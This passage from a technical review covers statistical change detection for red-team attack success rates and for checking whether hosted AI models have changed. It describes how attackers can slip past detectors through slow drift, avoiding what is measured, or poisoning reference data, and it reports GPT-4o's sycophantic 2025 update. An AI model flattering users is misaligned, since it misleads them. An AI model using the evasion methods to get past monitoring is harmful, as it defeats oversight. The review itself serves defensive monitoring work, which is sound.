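and the best a₀ is E/N. Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the old and current distributions are. For an old rate of 2.5% and a current rate of 5%, D is about 0.008. The red team's 400 old attempts are then worth about 54 current ones, so a₀ is about 0.135 and the estimate is 4.1%. Even a million old attempts would be worth only about 63. If the old rate had been 30% and the current one 50%, 1,000 old observations would be worth about six.

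The formula needs the difference between the rates, which a team can only estimate. Reznik shows that a rough estimate is usually good enough, because using twice the best power is only slightly worse than using the best one. Learning the power from the same data is harder. Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proved that with enough data, a learned power goes to zero if the old and new data differ at all, but does not settle at one when they agree. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) likewise concludes that complete pooling is impossible. Reznik considers only the failure to pool data that agree a real fault. A power near zero can be right for a huge old data set, because a tiny fraction of it may still count as many observations.

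Reznik also proves that discounting all the old data predicts better than discarding some of it and giving the rest full weight, when both methods count the old data as the same number of observations. The proof assumes that the old observations are equally relevant. If the rate is still drifting, recent results are more informative than earlier ones, and Reznik accepts that weights should then decline with age. Exponential forgetting does this by applying a power prior repeatedly. *Low-rank extended Kalman filtering for online learning of neural networks* (2023) shows that discounting each past observation by its age is equivalent to discounting everything learned so far at every step.

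The red team's example shows how much the choice matters. These are the typical errors, in percentage points, with the weights calculated above:

| Method | Steady rise | Jump in month 4 | Jump in month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best equal-weight window | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Exponential forgetting, λ = 0.61 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Power prior, a₀ = 0.135 for months 1 to 4 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The best window length differs by column, so the team would have to know what had happened to choose it. Each of the other methods uses the same weights in every column and never does much worse than the best window. The power prior does best when the rate jumps in the last month, which matches its assumption.

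### Rare events and returning strategies

All of these methods give little weight to old results, but some of those results may be the only evidence of a serious weakness. An attack that works once in 1,000 attempts has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in five months of the red team's tests, but only about a 10% chance in the latest month. With λ at 0.61, a success from a year ago counts for about 0.3% as much as a new one.

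The loss is worse when opponents adapt, because they can return to whatever the defender has forgotten, as happened with the spam filters in Dalvi and colleagues' experiment. The same thing could happen in fraud detection, where *FraudFox* (2026) uses exponential forgetting. A random walk poorly describes opponents who choose their next move based on what the defender currently watches for.

Han and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their adaptive window. It assumes no pattern in the drift, so it can't use data from an earlier season that resembles the present one. Indexing records by conditions makes it possible to use such data. Suppose that in January a red team recorded 18 successes in 300 role-play attacks, a rate of 6%. Attackers then gave up role-play, and the developer has not changed the model or its settings since. By December, exponential forgetting would count those 300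 attempts as about one. But if attackers return to role-play, 6% is still the best forecast for those attacks, because nothing that affects their success has changed. If the developer had instead replaced the model in February, the January results would have deserved much less weight immediately.

A result's age is often only a stand-in for changes in the model version, settings, defenses or type of attack. A team that logs these can reduce a result's weight when one of them changes, instead of every month. It can then average the rates for the different types of attack, weighted by how common it expects each type to be, as with the matchup tables for games.

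Other fields already weight some data this way. Li and colleagues cite banking rules that require at least 250 observations for risk forecasts, plus an additional 12-month period of market stress, so that a crisis still counts after markets have been calm. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) and *From priors to performance* (2026) both describe power priors that give each earlier data set its own weight. For a chess forecasting contest, Glickman chose the weights for two additional sets of games by how well they helped predict three later months, giving one set full weight and the other about half.

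Indexing by conditions divides the data into small groups. If the red team splits 500 attempts evenly among ten types of attack and two settings, each group has 25 attempts, and a group with no successes is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 11%. One of the methods in *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* reduces this problem by letting the weights for different sources inform one another. The team also can't index by a condition it never recorded, and an attacker who returns to role-play may have become better at it. The team can check the stored figure with a small new test. If the 6% rate still held, 50 new role-play attempts would have about a 5% chance of producing no successes.

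## Statistical tests that detect a change in behavior

The best weights for old results depend on whether and when the true rate has jumped. Statisticians look for such jumps with change detectors, which update a running score with each new result and raise an alarm when the results no longer fit the old rate.

### False alarms from repeated checks

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the analyst fixes the sample size in advance and runs the test once. Someone who monitors a system repeats the test whenever new data arrive, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. If a red team tests each month's results separately and nothing changes, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

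Repeatedly testing the pooled results also produces false positives. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated a survey experiment with no real effect and ran a standard test after every 10 respondents from the 100th to the 2,500th. In about 35% of 1,000 simulations, at least one test gave a false positive. According to *Always Valid Inference* (2015), this share can reach 100% if the checks continue indefinitely.

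A detector meant for repeated use therefore needs different measures of error. The detection delay is the number of observations between a change and the alarm. The false-alarm rate is how often alarms occur when nothing has changed. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) defines this rate as one divided by the average run length, the average number of observations before an alarm if no change ever happens. Raising the alarm threshold makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the delay.

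An analyst could instead limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. But Shin and colleagues warn that the delay in detecting a change then typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. Accepting an occasional false alarm is usually more practical for a system that runs for years.

### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", dates from a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. Suppose a red team's attack success rate has been 3%, and the team wants to know if it rises to 8%. CUSUM scores each result by how much likelier it is at the new rate than at the old one:

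- success: ln(0.08 / 0.03) ≈ +0.98
- failure: ln(0.92 / 0.97) ≈ −0.053

The team adds up the scores but never lets the total fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + score)

The test raises an alarm when the total reaches 5. About 19 failures cancel one success, so the total tends to rise only when more than about 5.1% of attempts succeed. At a true rate of 3%, the total falls by an average of 0.022 per attempt and keeps returning to zero. At 8%, it rises by an average of 0.08 × 0.98 − 0.92 × 0.053 ≈ 0.03 per attempt, which suggests it would take roughly 170 attempts to reach 5. The actual average is about 150, because the floor at zero cancels some of the early losses. A burst of successes can trigger the alarm much sooner, since six successes within 22 attempts are enough even when the total starts at zero.

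The floor matters because most of the record may come from before the change. Without it, 1,000 attempts at 3% would bring the total to about −22, and the team would then need about 900 attempts at 8% to reach 5.

These are approximate averages for the same detector at different true rates:

| True success rate | Attempts before the alarm |
|---|---|
| 3% (no change) | 9,000 |
| 4% | 1,700 |
| 5% | 600 |
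| 6% | 300 |
| 8% | 150 |
| 15% | 50 |

A team that makes 100 attempts a month would notice a rise to 8% in about a month and a half and a rise to 4% in about a year and a half, with a false alarm every seven or eight years. Tuning the detector to smaller changes helps only a little. Designing it for a rise to 5%, with the same false-alarm rate, would cut the delay at 5% from about 600 attempts to about 500. Shin and colleagues report that when the rates before and after the change are known, no method with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM. A team that needs a faster alarm therefore has to collect more data or accept more false alarms.

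### Bayesian change-point detection

CUSUM requires the analyst to specify both the old rate and the new one. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, instead estimate the "run length", or time since the last change. The analyst chooses H, the chance of a change at each step, and a starting assumption about what the new rate might be. The algorithm then keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates them after each new result:

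1. For each run length, predict the new result from the data in that run. Multiply the run's probability by the probability that it gave to the actual result.
2. Move a fraction H of every run's probability to a new run that starts with the next result. The rest stays with the old runs, each of which grows by one.
3. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Add the result to the data for each run that includes it.

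Suppose a red team has seen 9 successes in 300 attempts over three months, with almost no sign of a change. It sets H, the probability of a change, at 5% a month and assumes that after a change, any success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. In the fourth month, 12 of 100 attempts succeed. The probability of this result was about 0.08% if the old run continued and 1% if a new run began. The probability that a change occurred at the start of the fourth month therefore rises from 5% to about 41%.

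With 8 successes instead of 12, the probability of a change would fall to about 3%, even though 8% is far above the old rate. Under a new run, the probability is spread over all counts from 0 to 100, so 8 successes has a probability of only 1%, compared with 2% under the old run. If the team had assumed that the new rate would be at most 20%, the probability of a change would have risen to about 12%. The starting assumption about the new rate can therefore determine whether a moderate rise is evidence for or against a change.

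Adams and MacKay tried the algorithm on measurements from drilling a well, daily stock returns from 1972 to 1975, and the dates of coal mine disasters. In the drilling data, the estimated run length fell to zero at points that matched abrupt shifts in the rock. These examples illustrate the method but do not measure its delay or false-alarm rate.

### ADWIN

ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", requires no assumption about either rate. It keeps a window of recent results and shortens the window when the older part no longer matches the newer part:

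1. Add the newest result to the window.
2. Consider the ways to split the window into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁, and compare their averages.
3. If the averages for any split differ by more than ε, report a change and drop the oldest results. Repeat until no split differs by that much.

In a common version,

ε = √[ln(4(n₀ + n₁)/δ) / (2m)], where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

and δ sets the tolerance for false alarms. With 500 attempts before a change, 500 after it and δ at 0.002, ε is about 17 percentage points. A rise from 3% to 8% would go unnoticed. This formula comes from Hoeffding's bound, which holds for any outcomes between 0 and 1 and is therefore loose for rates near zero. MOA's *Dealing with Change*, a textbook chapter on data streams, notes that tests based on this bound have few false alarms but long delays. Many software versions use a tighter formula that takes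 the variance of the results into account.

*The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) explains that ADWIN's detection delay scales with the inverse square of the size of the change, so a change half as large takes about four times as long to detect. For large changes, most of the delay comes from how often the software runs its test. If it runs the test only after every 32nd result, the average delay is about 23 results. In *When to Retrain* (2026), setting δ to 0.002 produced no false alarms during calibration, while the slightly stricter 0.001 sometimes missed an abrupt change.

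### E-values

An e-value measures evidence, and analysts can use it to build tests that remain valid however often they check the results. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define it as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most one when the null hypothesis is true. Here the null hypothesis is that the success rate is still 3%. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) gives the likelihood ratio as the simplest example. For a possible rise to 8%, the e-value is 0.08/0.03 ≈ 2.67 for a success and 0.92/0.97 ≈ 0.948 for a failure.

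The e-values describe a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and stakes all of it on every attempt. A success multiplies the money by 2.67, and a failure multiplies it by 0.948. If the true rate is 3%, each bet is fair, because 0.03 × 2.67 + 0.97 × 0.948 = 1. A gambler who gets rich therefore has evidence that the rate is no longer 3%. Ville's inequality states how strong that evidence is:

P(the money ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

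To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching $20. Since the bets are fair, the gambler has at most $1 on average when the betting ends. If the chance of reaching $20 is p, that average is at least 20p, so p is at most 5%. By the same argument, the chance of ever doubling the money is at most 50%. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) uses this example to explain the inequality.

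If 8 of the first 100 attempts succeed, the gambler has $19.60, just short of the $20 needed for an alarm at the 5% level. With 9 successes, the gambler has about $55. The order of the results doesn't affect the final amount. When the survey simulation in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* used a test of this kind, the false-positive rate stayed below 5% despite constant checking.

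A gambler who starts betting long before the change has little money left when the change happens. A month with 3 successes in 100 attempts turns $1 into about $0.11, and a following month with 8 successes raises that to only about $2.20. CUSUM avoids this by topping the money up to $1 whenever it falls below that amount. CUSUM's total is the logarithm of the gambler's money, so its floor at zero corresponds to $1. But the top-ups are new money, so Ville's inequality no longer limits the chance of a false alarm.

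Shin and colleagues' e-detector restores a guarantee. In one version, the gambler adds $1 before every attempt and bets everything. While the bets are fair, the money on hand averages no more than the number of dollars added. If the alarm goes off at $1,000, the gambler must have added at least $1,000 on average by then, so a false alarm takes at least 1,000 attempts on average. The same argument guarantees only 148 attempts for the CUSUM detector above, because a total of 5 corresponds to e⁵, or about $148. CUSUM actually averages about 9,000 attempts before a false alarm, so a threshold based on the guarantee can be much too cautious.

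E-detectors do not require a full model of the data. Shin and colleagues applied one to the winning and losing margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points, and looked for a change in the average margin from −1 or worse to above +1. They set the detector so that false alarms would come at least 1,000 games apart on average. It raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had returned to the team.

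### Detecting change when outcomes are unknown

All of these methods require data on whether each attempt succeeded, which often arrive late or never. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, measured the effect of late outcomes on a detector that compares recent data with a reference window. The detector took 1,300 observations to detect a change in how outcomes depended on inputs, 2,300 when the outcomes arrived 1,000 observations late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 late. The delay did not affect how quickly it detected a change in the inputs.

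A two-sample distance measures how much two sets of data differ without using any outcomes. For an old sample X and a new sample Y, the energy distance is

2 × E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

Here E|X − Y| is the average gap between an old observation and a new one, and the other terms are the average gaps between two old observations and between two new ones. The distance between two populations is zero only if their distributions are identical. Suppose half of a model's old answers were 100 words long and half were 200, and all its new answers are 150. The average length has not changed, but the energy distance is 2 × 50 − 50 − 0 = 50.

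Maximum mean discrepancy replaces the gap with a similarity score k, called a kernel. Its square is

E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 × E k(X, Y)

If k is the negative of the gap, this measure is the energy distance. Other kernels can make the measure more sensitive to small local differences or to broad ones, but the analyst must choose among them. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, preferred the energy distance partly because it doesn't require this choice. The next section covers their monitor for AI services.

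Two samples from an unchanged source also differ by chance. A permutation test measures how much by pooling both samples and splitting them at random many times. If only 1% of the random splits produce a distance as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. Testing many features separately raises the risk of a false alarm, just as repeated testing does. With 20 independent features, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares many features of AI-written text and corrects for this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests.

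Conformal methods can flag a single unfamiliar case. The analyst scores the new case and every past case for how strange it looks, then calculates what share of all these cases are at least as strange as the new one. Suppose a security company has scores for 99 known apps, and only one of them is at least as strange as a new app. Counting the new app itself, two of the 100 apps are at least that strange, so the conformal p-value is 2%. If nothing has changed, a value that low comes up about 2% of the time.

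Transcend, which Jordaney and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies this idea to malware detectors. It compares each app with known examples of the class the detector assigned it, malware or harmless. If the app differs too much from those examples, Transcend rejects the detector's verdict, and a person can examine the app. A rising share of rejections suggests that the training data are going out of date. Transcend does not help with a new malicious app that closely resembles the harmless ones in the training data.

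An analyst can also turn a stream of conformal p-values into bets. While the data keep the same distribution, every p-value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so betting on low values at fair odds makes no money on average. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds a monitor on such bets and uses Ville's inequality to limit false alarms.

### Changes in inputs and changes in risk

An alarm that inputs have changed does not show that anything has become more dangerous. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a hospital program that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If more young adults arrive, the inputs change, but the training data included many such patients and their risk is easy to predict. If patients arrive who are much older than any in the training data, the inputs also change, and the predictions can become unreliable. If a new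 microbe is especially dangerous to children, the program's predictions for children become wrong even though the ages of the patients stay the same.

A monitor that tracks only outcomes also can't show whether the attacks or the model changed. If a red team switched to role-play attacks, as in the first section's example, CUSUM would eventually raise an alarm, but retraining the model would be a mistake because its defenses had not weakened. Running a separate CUSUM for each type of attack would avoid this mistake, but each would have fewer attempts and so would take longer to detect a change.

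Oda measured the consequences of such a mistake in two simulations. When only the inputs changed, retraining a prediction program used 2,000 checked outcomes and raised its accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. When the rule linking inputs to outcomes changed, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2%. Oda's detector tries to distinguish these cases by separately measuring how much the inputs changed and how much the outcomes changed for similar inputs. It gives a third result, "incomparable", when the new inputs are too unlike the old ones to determine from the data whether the rule has changed.

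### How the detectors compare

Oda compared several detectors on simulated streams of 20,000 observations, some with a change halfway through and some without. The rule changed in two kinds of stream. The smaller change, which Oda calls SEA, lowered an unadapted program's accuracy by about 5 points, and the larger one lowered it by about 26.

| Detector | Runs with false alarms | Missed changes | Delay when detected |
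|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% of SEA changes | 56–5,320 |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 21–660 |
| Page–Hinkley, a variant of CUSUM | 13% | 5% | 90–690 |
| D3, which uses inputs only | 0% | all rule changes | 1,000 |
| WATCH, Oda's version | 20% | 60% of SEA changes | 34–5,506 |
| Oda's detector | 0% | 0% | 500–1,650 |

DDM, the Drift Detection Method, raises an alarm when a program's error rate climbs about three standard deviations above its lowest level. Oda tried to tune the older detectors so that they had no false alarms on unchanged data. DDM had false alarms at every setting, and Page–Hinkley, once tuned this way, missed every SEA change. The results for Oda's own detector are good but come from few runs. It had no false alarms in 40 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 9%. Oda also designed the test streams. On strong changes, WATCH was much faster, with delays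 of 34 to 51 observations for the larger rule change.

Independent comparisons are less tidy. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, tested detectors that monitor the errors of a prediction program. On one stream with gradual changes, they varied the program and kept the detectors the same:

| Prediction program | Detector | Observations between false alarms | Delay | Missed changes |
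|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 9,728 | 518 | 40% |
| Naive Bayes | CUSUM | 91,195 | 2,858 | 60% |
| Naive Bayes | DDM | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% |
| Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 6,846 | 603 | 20% |
| Hoeffding tree | CUSUM | 70,801 | 975 | 40% |
| Hoeffding tree | DDM | 1,408 | 711 | 40% |

DDM had by far the fewest false alarms with one program and by far the most with the other, so a published false-alarm rate is little help in predicting how a detector will perform on a different system.

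Iovine and colleagues ran ten detectors on 16 datasets, using the same simple prediction method for all of them. Most detectors did worse on gradual changes than on abrupt ones. ADWIN found the largest share of changes and was among the fastest, but had more false alarms than most. Page–Hinkley and DDM had few false alarms but were slow. No detector was best on every measure. The researchers left every detector on its default settings, which probably put some of them at a disadvantage.

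Tests that allow constant checking can be slower to detect a change. A version of Oda's detector based on e-values had no false alarms in its test, but took 20% longer to detect a change than repeated ordinary testing, which doesn't protect against false alarms. For a monitor that runs all the time, that protection is worth the small delay.

### Adversaries who know about the detector

Most of these comparisons assume that a change happens for reasons unrelated to the detector, but an attacker can choose when the change begins, how large it is and where it appears.

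An attacker gains little by choosing when to change behavior. Shin and colleagues prove their limits on false alarms without assuming anything about when the change happens, so the limits hold even if the attacker picks the time after watching the data. The CUSUM statistic also cannot fall below zero, which limits how much an attacker can gain by waiting for a quiet period.

An attacker can do more total damage before the alarm by making a smaller change, although it takes much longer. Based on the CUSUM table above, an attacker who raises the success rate from 3% to 15% gets about 50 attempts before the alarm, which yields about 6 more successes than the old rate would have. Raising the rate to 8% yields about 7 or 8 extra successes, and raising it to 4% yields about 17.

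Slow change is even harder to detect when the detector keeps updating its baseline. Suppose a team compares each month with the average of the previous six, and the success rate rises by 0.2 points a month. Each month is then only 0.7 points above the average, which looks like noise. After two years the rate has gone from 3% to 7.8%. A team that kept the original 3% as a fixed reference would see a gap of 4.8 points. The CUSUM total, which also uses a fixed 3%, would start to climb after about 11 months. But a fixed reference also picks up every harmless change since it was set, so the team needs both kinds of comparison.

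An attacker can also avoid whatever the detector measures. If a company inspects only uploaded files, the attacker can use links instead, and no test on the files will show a change. Random selection helps when the attacker knows how the checks work but cannot predict which cases the company will inspect. If the company inspects a random 10% of all activity, an attacker has only about a 10% chance of completing 22 harmful actions without having any of them inspected. Random selection doesn't help if the people or programs doing the inspections can't recognize the harm.

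An attacker can also target the reference data. In the example with 99 known apps, suppose five of them came from an attacker who made them strange on purpose. A later app of the same kind would then have a conformal p-value of at least 6%, enough to pass a 5% cutoff. The company can reduce this risk by collecting the reference set from sources that attackers don't control, storing a copy that nobody can alter, and checking new additions against it. The stored copy would still contain anything an attacker planted before it was made.

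Shin and colleagues describe detectors that limit false alarms even when an attacker can alter a small fraction of the data. This protection makes small changes harder to detect. If an attacker might have altered 1% of the results, a rise from 3% to 4% could be entirely fake, and the team could not tell from the data alone. An attacker could also fake such rises to make the team waste time on false alarms and eventually raise its threshold.

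## Checking whether a hosted AI model is still the one that was tested

Most people who test a commercial AI model don't have a copy of it. They send requests to the provider's servers under a model name, such as gpt-4o, and read the answers. The detectors described in the previous section can help reveal when the provider changes something behind that name, provided the tester has chosen something useful to measure.

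### What sits behind a model name

A hosted model's name refers to a system with several parts. Its core is the weights, the numbers learned in training. The provider adds a system prompt, filters that block some requests or answers, and settings such as how long the model reasons. Serving software runs all of this on the provider's hardware, and a router decides which servers handle each request. The provider can change any of these parts without changing the name.

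Anthropic provides several recent examples. According to InfoQ (2025), a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour in August 2025, and a compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its coding tool, from high to medium because the program seemed to freeze while the model was thinking. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the complaints to this and two other product changes, none of which changed the model's weights or the API. One of the other two was a system prompt instruction to be less wordy. Together with other prompt changes, it made the model's coding worse, so Anthropic withdrew it after four days. The changes reached different users at different times, and Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems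 at first.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, mentioned in the first section, changed the model itself. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI revised the system prompt late that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, ChatGPT had served the old model, the new model, the new model with a revised prompt, and the old model again, all under the name GPT-4o.

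OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, all under the same name.

The April update had also generally done well on OpenAI's fixed test sets, and the small group of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, so someone who reran them after the launch would probably have found little wrong. One likely cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers.

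### Bound and unbound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis define what it takes for a test result to apply to later users of the same model name. Let i be the name and c the circumstances of a request, such as its date, region and account. Write r(i; c) for the configuration that handles the request, including every part that could materially affect the tested behavior. The name is stable over a set of circumstances C if

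r(i; c) is the same configuration for every c in C

Ristea and Mavroudis call this property referential stability. A claim about the model is bound for C if the name leads to a configuration and is stable over C. Otherwise, the claim is unbound.

Suppose a researcher tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 22, 2025, and found that it corrected users' false beliefs 80% of the time. If OpenAI changed nothing overnight, the result still applied on April 23, but it could not be assumed to apply for the whole month. A second researcher who got 40% on April 26 could not tell from the model's name whether the first had made a mistake, used a different method or tested a different model.

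Audits have the same weakness. When an auditor tests a model before its release, users have to trust that the released system is the same one. Ristea and Mavroudis also describe reports from December 2025 that xAI's model Grok could generate sexualized images of minors. Regulators in Europe and the United States responded, but it is still unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI later deployed to fix the problem.

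### What OpenAI's identifiers show

OpenAI's API can return an identifier, the system fingerprint, for the configuration that handled a request. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these readings between March 11 and May 10, 2026, divided equally among six model names. Every request used the same prompt, account and settings, so any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

| Model name | Share of readings with the commonest identifier | Different identifiers |
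|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Model names that include a date are supposed to refer to fixed versions, but even the most stable of them had 37 identifiers. OpenAI's documentation advises developers to treat a new identifier as a sign that the system has changed. If the most common identifier appears in 18.8% of readings, two readings picked at random will match at most 18.8% of the time. A developer who compared random pairs would therefore see different identifiers, and take them as a sign of change, more than four times in five.

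The readings show that configurations kept changing, but not that the models behaved differently. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the identifier depends on, so a new one could mean new weights or just a different server. The analysis also covers only the identifiers, not the answers that came with them. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the identifiers can't serve as a stable reference, and the data support this. Whether claims about these models are unbound is less certain, because the definition counts only material differences between configurations. OpenAI now lists the identifier field as deprecated and has left it out of its newer API.

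To learn whether behavior has changed, an outsider has to measure the model's outputs.

### Tracking log probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token it knows, and some APIs report the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these figures to detect changes:

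1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Most providers that offer them return between 5 and 20.
2. Repeat the request to build up one sample from an earlier period and one from a later period.
3. Average each token's log probability within each period. If a token is missing from a response, use the lowest value in that response.
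4. Calculate the average gap S between the two periods.
5. Use a permutation test to check whether S is larger than chance would explain.

With n tokens, and aᵢ as the average log probability of token i,

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ(earlier) − aᵢ(later)|

The averaging is necessary because the figures vary slightly even when the model has not changed. Servers process requests in batches, and both the hardware and the other requests in a batch affect the arithmetic.

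Log probabilities are much more informative than text. A tester who saw only the chosen tokens would need about 3,800 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an update that lowers the most likely token's probability from 90% to 88%. With access to the probabilities, the tester might need only a few answers.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered copies of five small open models. Its AUC was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a repeated algebra quiz and 0.670 for a test that compares samples of text. It could often detect a single step of further training. Hourly sampling would cost about $0.14 a year with this method, $332 with the quiz and $146 with the text comparison. All the methods had trouble detecting training with LoRA, which changes a model much less per step.

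They then monitored 189 endpoints (points of access to a model through a particular provider) from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each 24-hour period with the one before and raised an alarm when S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This produced 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many of these changes were real. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of those, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models whose weights are public, so publishing a model's weights does not ensure that every host serves it in the same way.

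The 19 OpenAI endpoints had no suspected changes in a combined 6.9 years of observation. They included gpt-4o-2024-08-06, for which Ristea and Mavroudis later found 129 identifiers. The two studies cover different months, but together they suggest that identifiers often change with little effect on outputs. However, finding no changes in 6.9 years is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4 per endpoint per year. The alarm rule was also far less sensitive than the laboratory test, so it could have missed smaller changes. A gpt-4o endpoint on Microsoft's Azure service did have a suspected change.

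Log-probability tracking works only where providers allow it. On OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, 23% of the reachable endpoints returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests made through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models, though it did not do so on its own API. A provider can therefore make this monitoring more expensive without intending to hide anything.

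### Testing prompts on which the model is undecided

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which needs only the text a model produces. A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output.

The method depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, the probability of choosing it is

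pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T), summed over every token j

At very low temperatures, small changes to a model are easy to detect on prompts where the top two tokens are tied, but nearly impossible to detect on others. If two tokens have equal scores and an update raises one score by 0.01, that token's probability at a temperature of 1 rises from 50% to 50.25%. Detecting this would take more than 600,000 answers from each version. At a temperature of 0.001, the probability rises from 50% to 99.995%, which a few answers would reveal. But if one token had started a full point ahead, the model at this lower temperature would have chosen it practically every time, before and after the update.

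Exact ties should almost never happen in theory. In practice, computers round the scores and the arithmetic varies between requests, so near ties are common enough to find by trial and error. B3IT works as follows:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each at a temperature of zero, and keep five that get more than one answer. An evenly tied prompt has a 75% chance of passing this check.
2. Send each of the five prompts 50 times and record how often each token comes back.
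3. At every later check, send each prompt three times and compare the answers with the record.

The comparison uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares. If an even tie has become a fixed choice, the distance is always 0.5. If nothing has changed, three answers will still all agree by chance a quarter of the time, which also gives a distance of 0.5. This would happen on all five prompts only about 0.1% of the time.

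On altered copies of nine small open models, B3IT achieved an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best text-only rival reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT did nearly as well as log-probability tracking.

The researchers also looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one on 78% of them. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed that in one case, Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with twice as many parameters. This confirmation is much stronger evidence of a model swap than a statistical alarm alone.

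Eight changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days works out to about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate from log-probability tracking. The two studies monitored different endpoints and used different alarm rules, so the difference doesn't show that changes have become more common.

B3IT can't monitor a model if the user can't see its first tokens, as with some reasoning models. Border inputs for one model also rarely work on another, so the user may have to search for new ones after a change.

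### Comparing whole samples of answers

Leshin and colleagues' Stability Monitor sends the same prompts to every model, so it needs no search. It collects a larger sample of answers each time, which serves as a behavioral fingerprint:

1. Send a fixed set of prompts several times each, for a total of 800 requests with answers of a few tokens.
2. Convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content.
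3. Calculate the energy distance between the new answers and the baseline answers for each prompt, and add up the distances.
4. Use a permutation test to obtain a p-value.
5. Combine the p-values from successive fingerprints into an e-value. If the evidence passes a threshold, report a change and make the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

To test the monitor, Leshin and colleagues ran models on their own server and changed one thing at a time. They replaced a Qwen model with a Llama model, moved to a newer version of Qwen, switched the serving software, and stored the weights at lower precision to save memory. The monitor detected each of these changes on the next fingerprint, but it took 18 fingerprints to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. That is a delay of 18 hours at one fingerprint an hour, or three days at one every four hours.

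These trials show that the method can detect several kinds of change. They were too few to establish its false-alarm rate, although the monitor reported only one change for each one the researchers made. Because the monitor compares every new fingerprint with one baseline, an unusual baseline could distort a whole series of results.

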